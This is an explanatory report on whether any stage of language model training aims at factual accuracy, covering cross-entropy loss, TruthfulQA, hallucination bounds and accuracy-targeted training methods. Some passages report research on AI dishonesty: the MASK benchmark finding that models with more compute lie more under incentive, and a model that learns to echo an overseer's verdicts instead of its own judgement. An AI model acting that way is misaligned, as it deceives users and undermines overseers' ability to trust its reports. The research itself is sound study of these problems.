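# Whether any stage of language model training is aimed at factual accuracy

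## The stages of training, and what it would mean to aim one at the truth

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model in several stages, each of which adjusts it to improve a score, such as how probable it makes a given text, how well a rater would like its answer, or whether its solution to a math problem matches the answer key. People use the finished models largely to find things out, so it matters whether any of these scores measures the truth of what a model says. Researchers and philosophers disagree about this, partly because they describe the training differently and mean different things by "aimed at".

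### Tokens, parameters, losses and rewards

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces a sentence. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that these probabilities depend on. Modern models have billions to trillions of parameters, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

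A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on an example, and training changes the parameters so as to make it smaller. For predicting text the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text reads "Marie Curie was born in 1867", with the year treated as one token. A model that gives "1867" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, while one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Backpropagation then computes how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this process, which lecture slides from UT Austin call "blame assignment", over trillions of tokens.

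Reinforcement learning gives the model's own outputs a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, which needs a text for the model to match, a reward needs only a way to score what the model writes.

### From web text to a chatbot

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model on trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code and other documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert, a base model from the Llama family completed "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

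Training after pretraining is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its historical template, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 in three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 on prompts paired with answers written by people, so that it would answer in a similar manner. The loss is again cross-entropy, now on the tokens of the written answer. Second, OpenAI trained a separate reward model on people's rankings of alternative answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Third, the fine-tuned model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The second and third steps together make up preference tuning. Some later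 methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a math answer against an answer key or runs tests on code. Lambert traces the name to Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek R1 in 2025. He says developers have since used more computing power at every stage of training, with a growing share of it going to verifiable rewards.

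### Accuracy and its neighbours

People call several different properties "telling the truth", and a single question can distinguish them. For example, a user might ask a model "When was this person born?" about an imaginary botanist whose birth certificate gives the date 12 October 1958.

Factual accuracy is the degree to which a model's statements match the world. If a model answers "12 October 1958" and that is the correct date, the answer is accurate even if the model guessed.

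Truthfulness is the disposition to avoid stating falsehoods. The reply "I don't know" adds nothing to a model's accuracy, but it can count in favour of truthfulness because it states no falsehood about the botanist. This follows the definition in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which lets a system stay silent in almost every case. *Truthful AI* also notes that a system that states nothing satisfies the definition perfectly, which is awkward, so it calls for developers to pursue usefulness as well. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. The model was neither accurate nor truthful, answering 3 July, 15 June and 1 January when the true date is in autumn.

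A model is honest if it says what it internally represents as true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition, in which an answer is honest if it names the value that is most probable given the model's own picture of the world. Suppose the correct year for the botanist is 1958, but the model's picture favours 1959. The model would then be honest in answering "1959", even though the answer is false. If it answered "1958" to go along with a user's hint, it would be dishonest despite giving the correct year.

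Lecture slides from Stanford describe calibration as whether a model's confidence reflects the probability that an answer is correct. It can only be judged over many answers, by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that gives the botanist's birth year as 1958 with 30 per cent confidence, and attaches the same confidence to a hundred other birth years, is well calibrated if about thirty of the hundred are right, even though about seventy are wrong.

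Faithfulness is agreement with a document the user supplied. If the user pastes in an obituary that misprints 1958 as 1985, the answer "1985" is faithful but inaccurate.

Published work does not always distinguish honesty from accuracy. *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, a 2025 paper on the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, observes that an influential early account of AI assistants often equated honesty with providing accurate information. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, did separate the two. They measured truthfulness instead of honesty because measuring honesty requires comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and they could not infer the beliefs of what they called "a big black box". They used two measures, TruthfulQA, which is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the rate at which the model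 made up information absent from a text it had been given. The second measures what this report calls faithfulness, since a summary that repeats an error in its source would pass.

That obstacle has shrunk since 2022. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave a model a task that supplied a reason to lie about some fact, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treated a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compared it with the earlier statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty can therefore diverge in practice as well as in theory, although the experiment inferred beliefs from patterns of answers rather than reading them from the model's internals. *The Singapore Consensus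 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true by examining its internal workings, but that in other cases honesty remains "operationally undefined".

Friedl and colleagues point out that a developer who cannot observe a model's beliefs cannot make a reward depend on them. The developer can still reward true answers wherever the truth can be checked, so a stage of training could in principle target accuracy even where it cannot target honesty.

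### Three places for an aim

A training stage can aim at accuracy through its loss or reward if that number is calculated by checking the model's output against facts. For example, a program might compare the model's answer with a register of births and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This reward changes with the truth of the answer but not with its wording. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the reward to train for a related aim, truthfulness, by favouring correct answers and favouring abstention over a wrong guess.

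However, a check is limited by the checker's accuracy. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer makes mistakes that can be learned, a fully capable model will learn to predict the engineer's verdicts, mistakes included. Even when every verdict in training is right, those verdicts cannot distinguish a model that reports its own best judgement from one that predicts the engineer's verdict. The two would give different answers on code whose faults the engineer would miss.

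Developers can also aim training at accuracy by choosing or writing accurate examples. Evans and colleagues suggested giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and adding notes on which statements are true. These methods change the data but not the loss. By contrast, the great advantage of ordinary pretraining, according to *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025), is that developers can collect text automatically, without considering what information it contains.

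Developers can also aim for accuracy through the instructions, by telling raters to value it when they write or compare answers. InstructGPT's raters were asked to weigh truthfulness among other qualities. With this approach, facts affect training only through the raters' judgement. Evans and colleagues warn that checking whether a statement is true can be slow, while it is easier to see whether it is witty or says something appealing. They also describe a borderline case in which people evaluate only truth, carefully and by clear criteria. The more directly their verdicts follow from evidence that anyone could inspect, the more this resembles a check in the reward.

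Kalai and colleagues say that post-training is often meant to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. Such a goal affects a model only once somebody changes a reward, a dataset or a set of guidelines to serve it.

All three differ from accuracy that rises as a side effect. A passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog explains how this can happen. If people are right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely than false ones, so a program built to produce likely text will tend to produce true text. The effect may extend beyond individual sentences. A statement's truth value can be recovered from a model's internal representations, although nobody labelled its training text as true or false. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is because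 truthful writers share features of style and content, which the model learns because they help it predict text.

The hard case is a model trained only to copy an encyclopedia. Its cross-entropy loss isn't aimed at accuracy, because it counts every token, "the" as well as "1958", and can be higher for a true sentence in words the encyclopedia did not use than for a misprint reproduced exactly. There are also no raters who could be instructed to reward accuracy. Whether the training is aimed at accuracy therefore depends on why the developers chose this data. It is if they wanted a reliable source, but if they wanted clean prose and a permissive licence, accuracy is a side effect, even though the resulting models would be identical.

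A practical test of whether developers who train a model on an encyclopedia are aiming at accuracy is whether they would correct or drop an article on learning that it was false. If they would, their selection procedure responds to facts. The encyclopedia could also serve as an answer key, with a program checking the model's answers against it. The reward would then be aimed at accuracy, but the check would include the encyclopedia's errors. Neither approach guarantees an accurate model. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce errors even if its training text contained none.

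### The sceptical argument

The case that no stage of training is aimed at accuracy has five premises.

1. Pretraining optimises the likelihood of text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning optimises the likelihood of demonstrations.
3. Preference tuning optimises predicted approval.
4. None of these quantities is factual accuracy.
5. These three stages are the whole pipeline.

Therefore no stage of training is aimed at factual accuracy.

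Premise 1 restates the cross-entropy loss. *TruthfulQA* (2021) concluded from this that models trained to predict human text "do not directly learn to be truthful". In the same year, Evans and colleagues argued that both imitation of web text and reinforcement learning from human reactions were likely to produce systems that state falsehoods "unless the method is modified for truthfulness". Premise 2 holds because fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text. For premise 3, Lambert describes the reward as the predicted probability that raters would choose a given answer.

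Premise 4 claims only that likelihood and approval are different quantities from accuracy, though they may correlate with it, even closely. The first four premises concern losses and rewards, so the conclusion follows directly if "aimed at" refers to those. Extending it to data and instructions requires further argument. Premise 5 concerns which stages the pipeline includes, and it is the premise that reinforcement learning against checkable answers bears on. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out more stages. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an Astral Codex Ten essay for general readers, traces the whole training process to guessing the next token.

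Some philosophers have contested the argument by pointing to the later stages of training. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a model that has only been pretrained lacks the connection to truth that belief requires, but replies that the models people talk to have been fine-tuned towards a reward "which includes truthfulness". There is a similar dispute over whether chatbots "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, answers that they can but don't have to, depending on how a model is made and which guardrails its developers add.

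## Pretraining rewards likely text, which is often but not always true

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so whether the text is true does not affect the loss.

### A loss that penalises the more accurate model

Consider a corpus in which the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 20 per cent of the time. The capital is Canberra. If a model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the remainder, its average loss on that token is:

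loss = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

A model that matches the corpus's proportions, with q = 0.8, has an average loss of about 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model with q = 0.99 has an average loss of about 0.93 nats. The second model is more likely to state the truth, but one sentence in five in the corpus names Sydney, and the model's loss on each of those is 4.61 nats. Further training on this corpus would push its probability for Canberra down towards 0.8.

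The 0.50 is the entropy of the corpus, the uncertainty that comes from disagreement within it. A model that sees only these words cannot achieve a lower loss. The other 0.43 in the second model's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's shares. Neither part depends on geography. If somebody swapped the two cities throughout the corpus, the lowest possible loss would still be 0.50, and a model would reach it by giving Sydney 80 per cent. Statisticians call this kind of task density estimation, and Kalai and colleagues accordingly define the optimal base model as one that matches the distribution of its training text.

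The answer a user sees also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, the model that copied the corpus will answer "Canberra" every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, one answer in five will be "Sydney".

Real models use more than five words of context. Suppose all the sentences that name Sydney come from one travel forum. A model that recognises the forum's style can bring its loss close to zero by giving Sydney a probability of nearly 100 per cent on the forum and Canberra nearly 100 per cent everywhere else. It has then learned to distinguish reliable writers from unreliable ones, much as Joshi and colleagues proposed, but the loss still rewards it for naming Sydney whenever the text so far looks like the forum.

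### Why prediction still requires facts

Pretraining can make a model more accurate because what people write depends partly on what is true. Most people who write that Canberra is the capital of Australia do so because it is. That fact also affects sentences about parliament, embassies and flights, so a model that has stored it will predict all of them better.

Liu, Lv and colleagues formalize this argument in *PretrainRL* (2026). They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). When a training sentence states the fact, lowering the loss raises the probability of the object given the subject and the relation. They conclude that the loss forces a base model to learn many facts.

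The most probable answer can be right even when most sentences on a subject are wrong, because people make different mistakes. If 40 per cent of sentences about Australia's capital name Canberra, 30 per cent Sydney and 30 per cent Melbourne, most of them are wrong, but Canberra is still the most probable answer. This works best for facts that many independent sources state, since those sources are unlikely to make the same mistake.

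It is harder to tell whether the loss ever favours a true statement over a false one that is equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. In one corpus the errors were random, while in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

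share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent, so it favoured the correct solutions more than their frequency alone would predict. When the false solutions followed a consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Most of that shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable regardless of their truth.

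A model may prefer correct solutions because a correct method helps it predict many other solutions, whereas it can only memorise a random error. If so, a consistent false rule would help just as much as the correct one. Krestnikov ran two experiments to confirm this explanation and reports that neither did. The preference was also absent in three smaller models, though the measure is biased downwards at those sizes. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn.

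These results come from one author's preprint, which used synthetic mathematics and models much smaller than commercial ones. There was also an exception, in which the models did favor the truth over a false rule that was constructed differently. Still, a model may discount scattered errors even when they are as common as the truth, but this gives little reason to expect it to discount errors that are consistent with one another.

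The experiment also shows that a test can easily exaggerate the effect. The usual method compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a higher probability in 87.4 per cent of these pairs. Much of that advantage arises because random errors can take many forms and the model splits probability among them, so each wrong solution is unlikely on its own.

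### Rare facts and facts that changed

The argument that prediction requires facts is weakest where the corpus mentions a fact only a few times. Liu and colleagues give the example of a corpus that says brand A's shoes are red far more often than it says brand B's shoes are blue. Suppose the counts are 1,000 and 1. A model that ignores the brand and always gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average loss of only about 0.008 nats on the colour. Learning about brand B would reduce this to zero. Unlike in the Australian example, the accurate model therefore has the lowest loss, but the difference is tiny.

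Liu and colleagues argue that models often take the shortcut, so frequent facts crowd out rare ones. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, was its 29th most probable, with a probability of about 10⁻³³. The model had some trace of the fact, but no realistic method of choosing tokens would have produced the correct answer.

Frequency may also interfere with a model's use of facts it can recall. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four developers a description that fitted two similar scientists, such as Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, followed by a detail that ruled one of them out, such as not having formulated special relativity. Across 2,925 questions, the error rates of eight model configurations ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. Models made many of these errors even though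 they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are very common in pretraining text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. Their evidence comes from the models' behaviour, and all the tested models had also been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show which stage caused the errors.

Facts that change over time cause a different problem. The correct continuation of "The president of the United States is" has changed repeatedly, and text from each period remains in the corpus after it stops being true. The loss treats an outdated sentence like any other. A model can learn to use dates in the surrounding text, but a user's question often contains none. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that this matters. It evaluated truthfulness in several languages and found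 that models handled questions of universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on time or context.

### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

With misconceptions and fiction, unlike rare facts, the corpus may contain the false statement more often than the true one. A model that predicts such text better will then be more likely to repeat the falsehood. *TruthfulQA* calls these answers imitative falsehoods and contrasts them with ordinary mistakes. GPT-3 made an ordinary mistake when it answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812 instead of 152,643. Nothing in its training text made that answer likely, so a larger model should do better. But GPT-3 also answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, and a larger model might do worse on questions like that.

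The benchmark tests this with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried an initial set on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. Since "No comment" counted as truthful, the graders also recorded whether each answer was informative.

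The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, and both truthful and informative on 21 per cent. The human baseline was 94 per cent for truthful answers and 87 per cent for answers that were both. It came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, so it doesn't measure how often people in general believe these misconceptions.

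Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Part of the small models' advantage came from answers like "You smash a mirror", which are true but uninformative. A multiple-choice version ruled out such answers by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to true and false reference answers. It tests pretraining more directly, because those probabilities are what the loss trains. Larger models still did worse, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

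The creators also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those questions. The phrasing of the original questions is therefore unlikely to have caused the false answers. This result indirectly supports imitation as the explanation, but the experiment did not trace the false answers to particular training documents.

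The 2021 trend no longer describes leading models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from January 2025, reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been post-trained, so its score is compatible with the original explanation of what pretraining alone produces.

The benchmark's original multiple-choice version also has a flaw. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on it without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a version that offers only two answers per question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* recommends the two-answer version because it prevents a model from picking whichever answer stands out from the rest.

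An audit called *Judging by the Cover* found that, even in this version, six surface features, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length, could distinguish true answers from false ones without the question. A high multiple-choice score may therefore partly reflect a preference for cautious wording. The same features may have lowered the 2021 scores, if base models assigned higher probability to plain affirmative sentences. The free-text results are less affected by this problem because people judged whether the answers were true.

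### Choosing the text

Developers can pursue accuracy by changing the training text instead of the loss function. If they deleted every sentence that names Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that gives Canberra a 99 per cent probability would have a lower loss than one that gives it 80 per cent. Doing this for a whole corpus would require a filter that detects false statements, and widely used filters score other qualities.

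FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, keeps web pages that a classifier rates highly for educational value. The rating scale covers relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not accuracy, so an inaccurate lesson could score well.

Developers were already giving more weight to reference works before Evans and colleagues suggested it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web crawl. Some developers also save their preferred sources for the end of pretraining. Ai2, a research institute, finished pretraining its open model OLMo 2 on a smaller mixture that included filtered web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers and questions with answers from Stack Exchange. Editors and users of such sources correct some errors, so these choices probably favour accurate text. But the developer is relying on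 the source's reputation instead of checking its statements.

An experiment at Meta suggests that general filtering may do little for factual accuracy on its own. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama, a web dataset strictly filtered for quality and safety. The model's average score on several factuality tests rose only from 42.3 to 44.0. The run was short and the model had already seen a large amount of text, so the result doesn't show what the same filters would achieve from the start of training.

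Krestnikov's results also suggest that removing scattered errors would help least where a model already discounts them, and that the consistent errors it does not discount look most like ordinary knowledge. A filter for style or coherence would therefore have no basis for rejecting consistent errors. Tan and colleagues add that if all false text were deleted, a model would get no practice in continuing accurately after a user has written something false.

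A more targeted approach is to end pretraining with a list of facts. Liu and colleagues tested this as a comparison for their own method, using the ordinary loss to train base models on questions and correct answers from PopQA, which contains many obscure facts. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 16.3 to 38.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 23.7 to 13.4 per cent for Llama3-8B.

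The training appears to have used the same facts as the test, so the gains measure how well a model stores chosen facts, not whether it becomes more accurate about others. The aim of accuracy came from the choice of data, because somebody selected the answers for being correct. The loss would have trained false answers in the same way.

### Changing the objective

Other researchers have changed the loss itself. Santosh Vempala, who worked with Kalai on why models hallucinate, suggested to IBM's online magazine, Think, that pretraining could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next-token prediction. He warned that this might have "other undesirable consequences". Researchers do not fully understand why the ordinary loss works so well for producing entire documents, so they cannot be sure a modified one would work as well.

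Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, had already tried something similar. They added a special token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary and continued the pretraining of existing models with a modified cross-entropy loss. When the model's most probable token matches the text, the loss is the usual one plus a penalty for any probability on the new token. When it does not match, part of the target moves from the token in the text to "I don't know". The part that moves is:

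λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the token in the text / probability of the model's favourite token)

Suppose the text correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.6. λ is then one third, and the loss trains the model towards two thirds Canberra and one third "I don't know". If the text instead wrongly names Sydney, and the model correctly gives Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, λ is 0.375 and the loss pushes the model away from the truth, towards Sydney and "I don't know". The modified loss therefore trains the model to express uncertainty about the text, which helps it express uncertainty about the world only when the text is accurate.

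The method substantially reduced false answers. Before the change, the model Mistral-7B answered 35.5 per cent of PopQA questions correctly and the rest wrongly. Afterwards, 78.1 per cent of the answers it gave were right, but it answered only 20.5 per cent of all questions correctly. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 64.5 to about 6 per cent of questions. On TriviaQA, the model still answered 52.0 per cent of all questions correctly, while the share of its answers that were right rose from 52.0 to 72.5 per cent.

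By this report's definitions, this improves truthfulness more than accuracy. As for Vempala's concern, Cohen and colleagues report that the change did not harm the models' ability to write long texts. But the share of correct answers fell sharply in their two smallest models, and the cost kept them from training any model from scratch this way.

PretrainRL, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead tries to replace false answers with true ones. For each question, the developers first find the wrong answers that the model is most likely to give to questions of that type. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from preference tuning that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred answer is the true one and the rejected answer is a likely falsehood:

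loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(true answer) − change in log P(false answer)]) + λ × ordinary loss

Each change is relative to a frozen copy of the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the weights β and λ. The loss falls when the true answer gains probability relative to the false one. Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary loss as a second term because training on the comparison alone can make the false answer less probable without making the true one more probable. Without the ordinary loss, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA fell from 13.1 to 9.7 per cent. With both terms it rose to 37.7 per cent, compared with 30.0 for ordinary training on the same facts. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 19.4 to 63.4 per cent.

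Some other abilities declined slightly. For example, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1. As with the simpler method, the developers apparently trained and tested on the same facts. Despite its name, PretrainRL also starts after ordinary pretraining has finished. Its loss does aim at accuracy, because it favours the answer labelled correct. But this applies only to facts in the dataset, and if a label is wrong, the loss favours the wrong answer.

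Tan and colleagues designed a method for ordinary documents, which have no answer key. It cuts a document into passages of 128 tokens and has the model write 16 alternative continuations. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each continuation for factual errors and gives it 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The method adds a score for general quality, then uses DPO to train the smaller model to favour the best continuation over the worst. The smaller model's average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same dataset.

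The reward in this method depends on a judge's assessment of accuracy, which can be wrong. The judge is instructed to assume that the original human continuation is accurate, but it may also use its general knowledge. These instructions conflict if a document names Sydney as Australia's capital. The judge's general knowledge also came from training on text, so it may include misconceptions from that text.

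The measured size of the improvement may also be unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B graded answers both in training and in several of the final tests, so the smaller model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-OSS-120B accepts. The average also includes the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two benchmarks that TurnTrout advises against using. However, the smaller model improved on every factuality test in the set, including those that use reference answers. Tan and colleagues trained some models from scratch with their approach, but those runs rewarded safety and quality, not factuality.

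## Why a model trained on true text still states falsehoods

The most that developers could do for accuracy by choosing data is to remove every false statement from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model trained on this cleaned text would still state falsehoods, because the cross-entropy loss trains it to match the distribution of the text, and a finite corpus leaves gaps in what it can learn. Their argument starts from how recognising a true statement relates to writing one.

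### From recognising valid text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues consider a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. For hallucinations, the errors are the texts that contain at least one plausible falsehood. All the training text is valid. They then define a yes-or-no problem, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must decide whether a text is valid. Half the time the text comes from the training distribution, and otherwise it is an error picked at random. The right answer is yes for "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" and no for "There is 1 G in CAT".

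A language model assigns every text a probability, so a threshold can turn it into a classifier that judges whether a text is valid, even though it was not built for that. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often.

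The main result is a lower bound on how often the model generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, usually far smaller than |E|. The term δ is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

An example shows why this holds. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so doubling the misclassification rate gives the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all errors. The model gives each of those a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects 30 per cent of the training text. If δ is zero, 30 per cent of the model's output also lies at or below the threshold. The few valid texts there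 each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 30 per cent must be errors. Together with the errors above the threshold, these make up at least 40 per cent of the model's output, less the small correction |V|/|E|.

The bound is almost exact for a fact the model has no information about. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the corpus, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73 per cent.

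The bound also helps predict which errors will occur. Correct spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the bound permits a low error rate. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles it is at the start of the sentence. Given one prompt that calls for each answer, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably counts them correctly.

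This argument treats a model as a probability distribution over whole texts, so it does not depend on the model predicting one token at a time. Any such distribution can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to fitting the distribution of language. They respond to the popular explanation, that a model produces an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has no true way to finish, by noting that people also produce one word at a time.

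The argument also holds for any division of texts into valid ones and errors, whether or not the valid ones are true, as long as the training text contains only valid ones. If the corpus described a fictional kingdom, the same bound would limit how consistently a model could describe that kingdom.

### Why ordinary training keeps δ small

The bound subtracts δ, so it would be weak if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy keeps δ small.

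Suppose 80 per cent of the training text lies above the threshold but only 70 per cent of the model's output does, so δ is 0.1. One simple change to the model is to multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, at a factor of 1, has size δ. Here that size is 0.1, so the loss can still fall. It is lowest when the factor is about 1.7, which raises the model's share to 80 per cent and reduces the average loss by about 0.026 nats per text. Once training has reached a minimum, no such improvement remains and δ is zero.

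The argument assumes that training gets close to a minimum and that the model is flexible enough to approximate the change. Both assumptions are plausible for large networks but not certain. Anyone with access to a base model's probabilities can also estimate δ directly by comparing how many training samples and how many of the model's outputs lie above the threshold.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the model with the corpus at a single threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it contains no information about the language. The bound therefore applies widely, including to poor models.

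### Birthdays and other facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know". Birthdays come close to this, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

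The important quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays, eight about Einstein and one about each of two town councillors. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent, even though two of the three people appear only once.

The singleton rate, the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimator. If one in five birthday statements in the corpus is about someone it mentions only once, about one in five further statements would be about someone it doesn't mention at all. The model can only guess those dates, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

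For N training examples, and at least |E| wrong answers to every question, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 possible wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the error rate is at least about 18 per cent minus δ. With one million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the bound drops to about 8 per cent. With 100,000 examples, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. The constants in such theorems are often larger than necessary, so a weak bound for small corpora does not mean that models trained on them make fewer errors.

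Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can produce a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) whose error rate, in the case with 100 million examples, is at most about 20.1 per cent. For perfectly calibrated models, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that any method can guarantee. This supports their rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong.

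The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which linked hallucination to "monofacts", facts that appear only once in the training data. Its theorem did not include prompts or the option to answer "I don't know", and the later work added both. The paper's typical monofact was that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Social media posts and meeting minutes are full of such details, which often appear nowhere else.

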